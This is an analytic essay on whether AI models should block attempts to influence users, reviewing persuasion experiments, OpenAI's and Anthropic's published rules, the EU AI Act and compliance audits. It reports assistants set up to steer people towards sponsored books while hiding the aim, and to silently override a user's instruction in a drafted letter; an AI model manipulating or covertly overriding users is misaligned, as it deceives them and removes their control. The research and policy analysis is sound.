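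The contrast between these safeguards matters more to the dispute over blocks than the size of the harm. A block on all influence would have prevented both the misleading arguments and the useful ones, whereas the instruction to be accurate removed about two thirds of the misleading effect and kept most of the useful one. This is a strong reason to try narrower rules first where claims can be checked, but a weaker one where they can't, such as when a user asks whether to have children.

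Rahman and colleagues studied a question of that second kind. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. Participants then discussed the ranking with an AI for up to ten minutes and ranked the companies again. The researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to defend, regardless of what the participant thought. For half the participants, the AI connected its arguments to their circumstances and values, such as their age, job and income.

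Of the people who got these personalised arguments, 59.2 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent of the others, and they moved further towards the AI's ranking. They noticed the personalisation and felt that the AI had influenced them more, but their ratings of how correct, trustworthy and likeable it was were not detectably higher. Adapting the AI's tone to their personality had no reliable effect on their rankings. The companies were about equally good investments, so the changes can't be called mistakes. But the researchers had assigned the AI's ranking by rotation, and a company with shares to sell could have assigned a different one.

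Throughout, the AI reminded participants that the decision was theirs. OpenAI's approved reply to the user who wonders whether to break up with her partner begins with a similar reminder. Since every version of the AI gave these reminders, the experiment can't show whether they reduced its influence, but personalised arguments still had more effect than general ones. A user who tells an assistant about her life so that its coaching will suit her also makes it better able to steer her. Other research on personalised messages has found mixed results, however, so the danger shouldn't be overstated. Rahman and colleagues report that in larger studies, a model's instructions and later training affected its persuasiveness more than personalisation did. Developers mostly control those, so a user could keep her personal details to herself and still face a very persuasive assistant.

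An assistant can also mislead people by defending what it takes to be their settled wishes. *When History Overrides Intent* describes an experiment with 360 people in which the assistant used earlier conversations to second-guess a new instruction. When it wrote a letter asking for a suspension instead of a cancellation and didn't point out the change, 75 percent of participants sent the letter, including 11 who said they still meant to cancel. When it openly resisted the instruction, people got less of the help they wanted and fewer sent a letter, but the letters they did send matched what they had asked for. This supports the view that an assistant that won't do what a user asks should at least tell her.

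In all of these experiments, the researchers set up the assistant to argue for a given side or to override an instruction. The results show what can happen under those conditions, not how often it happens in ordinary use. They give defenders of a block good reason to doubt that users can tell when an assistant is misleading them, but they don't show that a user who asks for an argument would usually be worse off for getting one.

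### What people say they want and what they choose

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 265 of 1,500 people (18 percent) opposed an AI that tries to influence users, and 12 asked for one. These counts don't establish overwhelming support for a block, because participants described in a few sentences how an AI should behave, and most didn't mention influence at all. They weren't asked whether an AI should argue with someone who requests it. The opposition category also includes complaints about political or commercial bias, which a person could make while still wanting the AI to challenge her.

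Many respondents also added exceptions to their instructions, such as allowing a behaviour only if the user asks for it. Some wanted the AI to tell them unpopular truths, and a few objected to existing safeguards as censorship. The survey is therefore more consistent with a default against pressing opinions on people than with a ban that users can't lift. Its respondents were English-speaking online workers, though from 75 countries, and they gave the first thoughts that came to mind.

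*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study with 305 participants and 23 everyday scenarios in which AI assistants took more or less initiative on a user's behalf. People broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, though they didn't always think this reduced their autonomy. This suggests that many people don't mind some steering as long as they take the final step themselves. It also suggests that asking people whether a system threatens their autonomy may not reveal everything they dislike about it. But the study gives only indirect support to either side, because an assistant that acts without asking raises a different problem from one that argues.

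People's choices complicate these answers. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, then asked which one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6 percent) picked the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants also preferred chatbots that agreed with them. They considered those chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased.

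That last finding casts doubt on the survey answers too. If people mistake agreement for impartiality, some of those who ask for an impartial AI might be satisfied with one that flatters them, and might object to a fair challenge as an attempt to influence them. Naveed and Fain found that people rated the assistant that judged claims on their merits as less respectful than the others, although it was instructed to be respectful. It averaged 3.66 on a five-point scale, while the most sycophantic version averaged 4.47. The researchers couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it.

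People don't always prefer a more agreeable assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared sycophantic, balanced and challenging assistants over three weeks and found no significant difference among the three groups in how quickly people's use of AI for subjective personal questions grew. So a company that makes its assistant challenge people won't necessarily drive them away, even if they give it lower ratings at first.

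These findings only modestly support the premise that users want to be influenced. Most people seem to prefer an assistant that doesn't push its views or disagree much, and one that volunteers objections would annoy many of them. But a company can't infer from an average preference how to treat someone who asks for objections. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, more than four in ten people preferred the neutral or the challenging assistant. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely than others to say it gave the most objective advice, and a strict influence block would remove that option.

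## Autonomy as a reason to keep the block

People who choose an assistant that challenges them also give whoever runs it more power over their opinions. Defenders of a block worry about that power, and they can appeal to autonomy just as their critics do. If autonomy includes independence from other people's control, a company that declines to shape its users' minds may be respecting their autonomy. How broad a block this justifies depends on what is wrong with the company having that power.

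### Control by someone else

A man may stop following the news because he has a new baby, or because his assistant keeps steering him away from it. He ends up equally uninformed, but in the first case nobody has imposed anything on him.

In a passage that Collins quotes, Hausman and Welch suppose that subliminal messages work and a government flashes "Brush your teeth!" during television programmes. They compare a viewer who brushes his teeth as a result with a driver who wears a seat belt only because the law requires it. The driver may resent the law, but she knows about it and decides to obey, whereas the viewer doesn't know what moved him. Although the message is milder than the law and just as well meant, Hausman and Welch think it may threaten liberty more, because it weakens people's control over their own evaluations. They object to influence other than rational persuasion, so their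 argument is no reason to stop an assistant from presenting evidence.

Drawing on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, Schmidt sets out a broader version, which he then rejects as an objection to government nudging. One party has alien control over another if it has power to influence the other's life and the other doesn't control that power, even if the power is never used. A company that has never pushed a political view on anyone would still have alien control if it could retrain its assistant next week without answering to its users. This version can also cover rational persuasion, since a company that decides which sound arguments hundreds of millions of people hear has great power over what they think.

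Pettit's standard also counts against voluntary blocks. A company that adopts a block can later drop it, so its users depend on its goodwill as much as before. By that standard, they would be free of alien control only if the company couldn't lift the block on its own, for example because the law required the block.

The best reply is that power over people is acceptable if they control it. In Pettit's example, someone who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the candy cabinet but can get it back at 24 hours' notice. The partner interferes with his choices without imposing her will on him. Schmidt adds the example of a person who asks someone to serve his dinner on smaller plates. Control doesn't have to be constant. A rider who lets her horse wander is still in control if she can pull on the reins when she wants to. But Schmidt distinguishes control from consent, because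 if the man had agreed to the locked cabinet and could never get the key back, he would have consented but lost control.

A user's request therefore answers this objection only while she can withdraw it. An exercise coach is like the partner with the key if it stops when she tells it to, but not if it argues when she cancels. Hidden influence doesn't meet this condition because users can't withdraw from something they haven't noticed. Unrequested influence doesn't meet it either, unless users can control it in some other way, such as through a setting or a regulator acting for them.

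Schmidt thinks private companies mostly fail this test now. Health clubs, for instance, exploit people's optimism about how often they will exercise by locking them into bad contracts. He proposes democratically controlled public policy, which can replace some private nudges, regulate or counteract others, and leave many in place. He doesn't ask companies to stop influencing people, because they could hardly avoid it.

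### One adviser for a billion people

One financial adviser may lead her clients to buy too much property, while another may lead his to buy too little. Suppose that 10,000 advisers each push their clients in a random direction, typically by 5 points on some scale. If their biases are independent, the average push across all clients will typically be about 5 ÷ √10,000, or 0.05 points. If everyone instead consults a single model whose bias is typically the same size, the average push will be about 5 points. The errors no longer cancel out, even if no client gets worse advice than before. Human advisers' biases aren't fully independent, because they read the same textbooks, but no human adviser has anything like the billion weekly users that Conlon and Schwardmann report for ChatGPT.

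Small pushes do change opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about publicly debated topics, including the death penalty and standardised tests, with the help of biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that one biased model with enough users could sway a whole population's position on a policy.

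When AI assistants push many users in the same direction, the average opinion moves, but the range of opinions doesn't necessarily narrow. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that the range narrows too, because models favour the most common patterns in their training data and users absorb those patterns. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which people and models learn from each other until a population becomes confident of false beliefs. It reports that the variety of concepts in real chatbot conversations fell around the release of new model versions, which the researchers consider partial support for the hypothesis. Uniformity can do harm even if the shared advice is good. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that decision-makers who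 converge on one algorithm can make worse decisions collectively, even when the algorithm is more accurate for each of them individually.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), the largest direct test, found no narrowing of opinion. In the study, 4,088 Americans talked to one of six leading models about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. The six models changed people's views in very similar ways, as people worried about scale would expect. But opinions spread out slightly after the policy discussions, by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and this change didn't differ significantly from the control group's.

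The direction of the changes is also somewhat reassuring, because it tended to match the results of deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the proposals with each other. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the models worked by the same means. Ten-minute conversations also can't rule out a narrowing that takes years. Conlon and Schwardmann found that decisions converged more among people who use AI at least weekly, but people who agree because they have learned the same facts haven't lost any autonomy.

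Critics of blocks can reply that a uniform refusal also affects everyone at once. If every major assistant declined to discuss whether a new vaccine was safe, hundreds of millions of people would lose the same source of correction. By Ivanković and Moles's reasoning, a company that could predict which beliefs would survive would be accountable for them. This reply is only partly successful. Refusal leaves people with their existing, varied opinions, so it is less likely to make them think alike, but it does the most damage where most people share the same mistake. Variety among assistants might help more than refusal. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) suggests that chatbots could present several perspectives instead of speaking as a single persona.

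A user's request can't fully answer the concern about scale, because she can't consent on behalf of everyone else whose public debate grows narrower. But requests do reduce the problem. If one person asks for the case for higher taxes and her neighbour asks for the case against, the assistant pushes each in the direction they chose. Its answers may still carry a bias that doesn't depend on what people ask for. Scale is therefore a good reason to stop assistants from volunteering opinions on contested public questions, and to test them for hidden leanings. It has little bearing on private goals such as quitting smoking, because it would do no harm if every smoker stopped wanting cigarettes.

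### Whose interests the assistant serves

A friend who talks someone into running usually has nothing to gain from it, but an assistant belongs to a company that needs revenue. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured the effect commercial aims can have. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books in a real e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from it, using either an ordinary search page or a conversation with one of five leading models.

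| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page that listed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Only 22 percent of people who talked to the persuading chatbot reported noticing any bias, and 15 percent did when it also had instructions to hide its aim. They showed little regret about their choices, and when offered a dollar instead of the book, they kept the book about as often as people who had used the search page. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups exposed to persuasion.

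If autonomy only requires people to endorse their choices, most of these readers kept their autonomy. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot sold each book for reasons that had nothing to do with the reader. If autonomy means independence from others' control, the readers clearly lost some of it, even if they enjoyed the book.

Asking for advice did not protect these readers. Anyone who consults a shopping assistant wants it to influence their choice, but for their own benefit. The argument from commercial interest therefore also applies to influence that users request, which makes it one of the defenders' best arguments.

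This argument is about aims, however. Patients have reason to distrust a doctor who takes money from a drug company, but the sensible remedy is to control the payments rather than forbid doctors to recommend drugs. The experiment supports the same remedy. Listing the sponsored books first in a chat had no significant effect compared with the search page, while instructing the models to promote them more than doubled the share of people who chose one. A ban on paid persuasion would have prevented most of the effect and still allowed the models to discuss books.

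Defenders can answer that such a ban is hard to enforce. Salvi and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to audit these systems without access to their objectives and logs. They add that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content after earlier calling advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". A company may also pursue an interest without writing any instruction, for example by training its assistant to keep people talking. Owners with political aims could use the same methods to promote a candidate. And users can't always leave a provider they distrust. Klenk mentions that some people grieve when an update changes a chatbot they are attached to, which shows how far they depend on a commercial platform.

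A total block has these serious difficulties too. An owner who would secretly break a rule against political persuasion would also secretly break a rule against all persuasion, and inspectors would need the same access to catch either violation. The one advantage of a total block is that outsiders may recognise violations more easily, since any attempt to persuade would count.

### What users can't see

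A user sees an assistant's replies but not its instructions, its training or what it tells other people. Researchers can compare users with a similar group who didn't use the assistant, but a user can't compare herself with the person she would have been without it. If her view of euthanasia changes over a year of conversations, she may never know whether the assistant caused the change.

Disclosure is the obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. The most encouraging result comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a 2026 experiment in which a campaign's chatbot shifted attitudes to a policy by about 13 points. Telling people beforehand only that they were talking to an AI made no difference, but also telling them about its persuasive purpose and practices cut the shift to 6.3 points. People given the fuller disclosure argued back more and rated the conversation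 as more manipulative. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments set in a medical context, in which people followed fewer wrong suggestions when a warning emphasised how often the AI made errors instead of how often it was right.

Other warnings failed. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment made no significant difference. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Scientific American that the researchers warned people about the bias before and after the task and "nothing helped". This may be because people can argue back in a debate if they know its purpose, while someone who accepts a suggested end to a sentence doesn't notice there is anything to dispute. Schmidt cites a study in which telling people about a default for advance medical directives didn't make the default less effective.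 He uses it to show that nudges can work openly, but it also suggests that knowing about an influence may offer little protection from it.

Warnings can also make people resist good arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions by arguing for the consensus among academic economists, with instructions not to fabricate evidence. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A warning that makes users distrust every argument equally makes them harder to manipulate without helping them judge which arguments are sound.

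Records may help more than labels. If a user writes down her views before she starts and keeps the conversations, she can see when a view changed and what the assistant had told her by then. She still can't see what she would have thought otherwise, but a company or an independent researcher could estimate the effect on users in general by comparing groups. Schmidt's standard is realistic because it requires only that a watchful person could detect each nudge with reasonable effort, and public interest groups can keep watch on others' behalf. Smaller plates in a cafeteria meet that standard, but an assistant that gives each user different private advice meets it only if outsiders can examine its instructions and a good sample of its conversations.

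Unequal knowledge thus gives a strong reason to block hidden influence, even when users ask to be persuaded, because they may not know how the persuasion will work. It gives little reason to block an argument that users can read, check and show to a friend. But users can't see which arguments an assistant has left out, so even open persuasion needs some outside checking.

### Mistakes that last

No policy will perfectly separate good influence from bad, so some assistants will manipulate people and others will refuse help that people needed. Defenders of a block think manipulation is the worse mistake because it may last and go unnoticed, while a user who is refused help knows it and can look elsewhere.

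Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above the middle of a nine-point scale and raise those below it. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and were 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of acts that people hadn't discussed in moral terms stayed about the same.

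The study is small, and its design is prone to a statistical error. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot was pushing ratings in the same direction. The average rating for the other acts stayed stable, but this doesn't exclude the error, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up could cancel out. The researchers report that further analyses ruled it out. They also infer that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing or likeable than the neutral one. This is weak evidence, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them and remain unimpressed.

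Complaints may not expose the mistake either. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* reports a finding by Sharma and others that users give higher ratings to conversations that risk moving them towards false beliefs or actions against their own values. A company that relies on ratings could therefore take manipulation for success. Klenk adds that relying heavily on persuasive systems may erode people's capacity for independent judgement, which would make them worse at noticing later mistakes. He also warns that if a technology becomes entrenched before anyone has examined it, its bad effects can be hard to reverse.

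The argument can be put in numbers, though these are invented. Let *p* be the share of influence that is manipulative, *M* the average harm from allowing it, and *H* the average loss from blocking influence that would have helped. Blocking everything is better than allowing everything if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

If manipulation is ten times as bad as missing out on help, a block is better whenever more than one case in eleven (about 9 percent) is manipulative. If half of the users who miss out find equally good help elsewhere, *H* is halved and the threshold drops to one in 21 (about 5 percent). But if nobody can find equally good help elsewhere and the two mistakes are equally bad, a block is better only when more than half of cases are manipulative.

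So the argument depends heavily on whether users can get help elsewhere, and those who can't afford a human coach or counsellor may not be able to. The harm from missing out on help can also last as long as the harm from manipulation. If a man would have stopped drinking this year with an assistant's help but instead stops ten years from now, he won't get back his health or perhaps his marriage. Such losses can go unnoticed too, as when someone never finds out that she would have loved music.

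Unlike the other arguments, this one could justify blocking all influence, including open persuasion that the user requested. But a request normally lowers *p* if the assistant didn't induce it. It also raises *H*, because people usually lose more when refused something they want. Both changes weaken the case for a block, one on each side of the inequality. The case remains strongest for lasting changes that a user would find hard to notice or undo.

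### A block until the safeguards exist

Defenders can combine these arguments into a case for blocking even requested influence for now. A request makes influence acceptable only if the user can withdraw it, the assistant works for the user rather than a sponsor, and somebody can check the assistant's methods. If a company can't yet guarantee any of this, it can't give users what they are asking for, and refusing may respect their autonomy better than agreeing.

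The argument for a temporary block, lifted once safeguards are good enough, is probably the best defence of a broad block. Its weakness, on Pettit's view of power, is that the company would decide when its safeguards were good enough. The company might be in no hurry, since a scandal would hurt it, while users would be the ones going without help. A temporary block would need a deadline or an outside judge to keep it from becoming permanent.

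Users also need more protection with some requests than with others. A woman who wants six months of coaching from her gym's assistant would be wise to wait until she knows what the gym has told it to sell. A man who wants to spend one evening arguing with an assistant about the shape of the Earth needs less protection, because he can check the evidence himself and end the conversation when he has heard enough.

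## Rules that let users permit influence

A company could protect both of these people by blocking influence until a user asks for it, and by attaching stricter conditions to requests like the woman's. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude, have published rules that partly do this, and European law allows such rules. The rules avoid the simplest complaint about disrespect because they don't override users who ask for influence. Companies must still decide who can give permission and what it covers, and their defaults affect everyone who never asks.

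### From "inform, not influence" to "Change my mind"

In May 2024, OpenAI wrote that its assistant should "inform, not influence", and so by default should not change anyone's mind. If the facts clashed with this aim, the assistant should still present them, but acknowledge that users can believe whatever they want. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a critical commentary, called this weird and objected that if information changes someone's mind, "that is a feature". The distinction between informing and influencing was also shaky, since belief in conspiracy theories still fell substantially when Costello and colleagues told a model to inform people instead of persuading them.

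Even in 2024 the principle was only a default, and OpenAI let developers and users decide anything its firm rules didn't cover. A user could therefore arguably have overridden the principle by asking for arguments, but none of the examples in the announcement showed this.

Under the version that OpenAI published in October 2025, the assistant should generally argue for any position a user names, such as limiting city buildings to three storeys. It should also argue that Stalin was a good leader if asked, though the approved reply mentions the millions of deaths under his regime. A user who writes "Change my mind" about taxes gets an argument because "Most persuasion is permitted by request".

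The same document forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", and asks it to support their explorations "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions". Taken literally, the second phrase rules out the approved reply about taxes, which tries to influence a conclusion. The best way to reconcile the phrase with that reply is to read the ban as covering only aims that the user didn't choose. When a user asks to hear the case for taxes, the aim is his. If he hasn't asked, the assistant may explain that no evidence supports a theory, but it shouldn't try to persuade him. A user who merely insists that the Earth is flat would therefore be treated much as he would have been in 2024.

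OpenAI also accepted part of the argument that withholding influence isn't neutral. It wrote that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is "itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo. But it conceded this only about refusals. A user who asks whether euthanasia should be legal normally gets the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without a verdict, and that answer will change some people's minds too. OpenAI admits that staying neutral may be controversial, and defends it on the grounds that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". No assistant with so many users can fully avoid shaping humanity, but OpenAI has at least published a reason for its default, as people who deny that blocks are neutral can fairly demand.

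### Who can lift which rule

OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Neither users nor outside developers can override rules at the top two levels, root and system. The other three levels, in descending order, are instructions from developers who build products on OpenAI's models, users' instructions, and guidelines. Objectivity is a user-level default, so a user can switch it off, but only by saying so explicitly. A hint can be enough to override a guideline. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing.

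OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that defaults like objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". This is a sensible protection, because an assistant mustn't assume that a user who sounds unsure of her religion wants to be talked out of it. The drawback is that some people who would welcome persuasion won't think to ask for it, though the assistant can ask whether they want it.

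The assistant's own messages have no authority, so it can't give itself permission to persuade. But if it talks a user into asking to be persuaded, her request has a user's full authority. An instruction's level of authority depends only on who gave it, so the levels offer little protection against requests that the assistant induced.

These rules also handle changes of mind crudely, because a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one at the same level. Once Alice asked for a burger, she would lose the protection of her earlier instruction, whatever had changed her mind.

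Developers' instructions can stay in force even when a user asks the assistant to drop them, because they outrank users' instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2024, a developer has set up an algebra tutor that gives hints but no solutions. A ninth-grade student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, and OpenAI marks a reply that keeps giving hints as ideal. An adult who chose such a tutor because she knew she would be tempted to give up could be grateful that it didn't give in, but a student whose school chose it has less reason to be grateful.

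The same ranking lets a developer permit influence that the user doesn't know about. In an example from 2025, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the approved reply begins with "No" and argues against it. OpenAI notes that the user may not know that the developer has changed the default. The reply is consistent with the ban on the assistant pursuing its own agenda, because the agenda is the developer's. But the experiment with secretly sponsored books suggests that users have at least as much reason to fear a developer's agenda as a machine's. If a rule is meant to let users permit influence, a developer shouldn't be able to do so on their behalf, at least without telling them.

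OpenAI makes stronger promises about its own products. It says it will never use system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, and that it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit rather than revenue. These promises help, but OpenAI could withdraw them, so they don't give users control, in Pettit's sense, over OpenAI's power.

Users still cannot change a few things, including the section with the example about breaking up with a partner. The model should also "default to inaction" if two root-level principles conflict. That is reasonable when the alternative is an irreversible act, such as deleting files. In a conversation, it has the same problem as inaction baselines, because a frightened user who gets no answer may be affected as much as one who gets a bad answer.

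### The 2026 revision

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a version of the spec organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) says that the order of authority hardly changed and that users can still explicitly override the defaults at their level.

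In a new passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI addresses users who may regret what they ask for. It warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs and risks paternalism. The assistant should instead consider how the user might respond to facts she has missed or to a chance to think. If she is about to send an angry email, it can mention that she may regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

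This is close to what Alice needs when she asks for a burger after a bad day. The assistant can remind her of her earlier instruction, but if she insists, the new passage gives it little basis for refusing. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers nobody would dispute, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The email example has this fault, because almost anyone would want the reminder. A more useful example would be Derek, who has heard that he will dislike being a poet and still asks for help becoming one.

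### Anthropic's reliance on judgement

*Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its general-access models, permits or forbids influence mainly according to its method. Claude may try to change people's beliefs with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to their emotions or interests if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic takes this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

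Claude doesn't need a user's permission to persuade them rationally. But Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and to encourage people to think for themselves, partly because Claude talks to so many people. When a user asks for a persuasive essay or a one-sided argument, Claude isn't lying by writing it, because both Claude and the user know it may not reflect Claude's own views.

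The smoker who wrote "Manipulate me" would probably get most of what she wanted under these rules. Claude could show her pictures of diseased lungs, because the fear they appeal to is accurate and relevant. It could also count her smoke-free days and tell her why. It shouldn't frighten her with an invented study, even with her permission.

Anthropic criticises paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, but it also worries about flattery and encouraging people to depend on Claude. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but someone who has said she wants to become a better programmer probably does. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

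This test suits most everyday requests, but it requires predicting what someone would think on reflection. In its new passage, OpenAI warns against treating such predictions as decisions. The predictions are least reliable for the users who need the test most, because someone who has talked to an assistant every night for a year may approve of the habit partly because of those conversations. The obvious remedy is to ask her, and to give her answer less weight the more the assistant has shaped it.

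The larger difference between the two companies is that Anthropic generally prefers trained judgement to strict rules. It concedes that judgement comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability", and thinks firm rules make more sense where mistakes are severe or where people could exploit the lack of rules. If OpenAI's assistant refuses a user who wants to be argued out of her religion, she can point to a sentence in OpenAI's rules. With Claude, she depends on its judgement agreeing with hers, but Claude may be better at detecting that her husband is pressuring her to ask.

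### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Like the 2023 draft, the final text of Article 5(1)(a) bans only manipulation that impairs people's decisions and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It applies even when the manipulation distorts their behaviour unintentionally. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

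The article makes no exception for users who consent. The version that the European Parliament adopted in 2023 did make one, for subliminal techniques used in approved therapy with patients' specific informed consent. In the final Act, consent appears only in Recital 29, part of the preamble. Under that recital, the ban shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, if it follows medical standards, for example by requiring the patient's explicit consent. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they can't create an exception on their own. Under the same recital, the ban can apply even if a company didn't intend the harm, and harms can accumulate over time. This matters for influence that training has produced by accident.

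The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. A lawful persuader is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to assess it and choose freely. According to the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up habits such as smoking is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the AI Act.

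Neither form of the autonomy objection is very strong against a law this narrow, because the law allows honest argument and coaching and isn't presented as keeping users' minds free of all influence.

Its weakness is that it does not prohibit much manipulation. The readers whom a chatbot steered towards sponsored books lost some control over their choice, but buying a novel they didn't need is hardly a significant harm. Other laws, such as those on unfair commercial practices, may cover that case. The rule also lets a good outcome excuse a hidden technique, as in the example of the smoking chatbot, which is uncomfortable for anyone who cares about autonomy more than welfare. Users who had never agreed to the technique would have a fair complaint even if they all stopped smoking.

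### Permission by topic, and help that users apply themselves

A company could ask for more precise permission than any of these rules require. Users might choose on a settings page which topics an assistant may try to influence them about, and by which methods. A user could allow arguments and reminders about exercise but not guilt, and forbid any attempt to influence her politics. Each permission could have an end date, and the assistant could show its current aim at the top of the conversation. A program could then check several of the conditions for valid consent.

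Such a page is itself choice architecture. Most users will probably never open it, so if the boxes start out empty, some will miss help they would have liked, and if the boxes start out ticked, most will have "permitted" influence they never considered. Empty boxes are better because a user can still ask for help in conversation, whereas someone who doesn't know about a ticked box can't object to it. Topics also overlap. A man who lets an assistant influence how he spends money may be surprised when it discusses his marriage, even though his marriage may explain his spending.

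Another approach is to give users the means to change themselves. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with boosts, which build people's competence to make their own decisions. A patient might learn to turn the percentages in a leaflet into numbers of people out of a hundred. She can use this skill for the rest of her life, including to check claims made by whoever taught her, whereas a nudge usually works only while someone keeps it in place.

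Samuli Reijula and Hertwig apply this idea to nudging. In self-nudging, people learn how their surroundings affect them and rearrange those surroundings for their own purposes, for example by keeping sweets on a high shelf. The choice architect and the chooser are the same person, so nobody else has imposed anything on her. She also knows how the method works and can move the sweets back.

An assistant that teaches self-nudging still influences its users, since it decides which tricks to mention. But users can try a trick, judge the result and drop it without the assistant's agreement, so they don't have to trust the company as much. This is probably the best answer to Pettit's worry about uncontrolled power, and it resembles what OpenAI now means by human agency.

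Changing one's own surroundings isn't a complete substitute for persuasion or coaching. A person who wants to stop resenting her sister, for example, has no object she can move out of reach. Boosts, which build people's decision-making skills, also take effort that exhausted people may not have. They can be paternalistic too. Someone who asks for a persuasive case against her own thesis has reason to be annoyed if she gets a lesson in critical thinking instead.

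Developers who train assistants with an influence penalty can exempt changes that users request. In the earlier invented example, this worked well as long as the assistant rarely induced the requests. If users gave explicit permission by ticking boxes on a separate page, a detector wouldn't have to guess from the conversation what they wanted. An assistant could still be rewarded for getting people to tick more boxes, so developers would have to leave newly ticked boxes out of the exemption until someone had checked why users ticked them.

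### Do models follow the rules?

A user's permission has little effect if models ignore it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) concedes that Claude's outputs may not always meet the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI makes similar admissions about its own models.

*SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models with 2,360 prompts, in which language models judged whether the replies followed developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models were better at presenting varied political opinions and at avoiding judgemental refusals. They therefore seem to have been more reliable at giving users the perspectives they asked for than at avoiding manipulation, which is the opposite of what rules based on permission require. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 percent on an earlier version of Anthropic's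 constitution. These models are now old, and their successors may differ.

In a newer test by OpenAI itself, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses of the rules. GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons before it replies, graded each reply from 1 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. Some of the improvement is an artefact, because the rules had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own replies, which scored highest.

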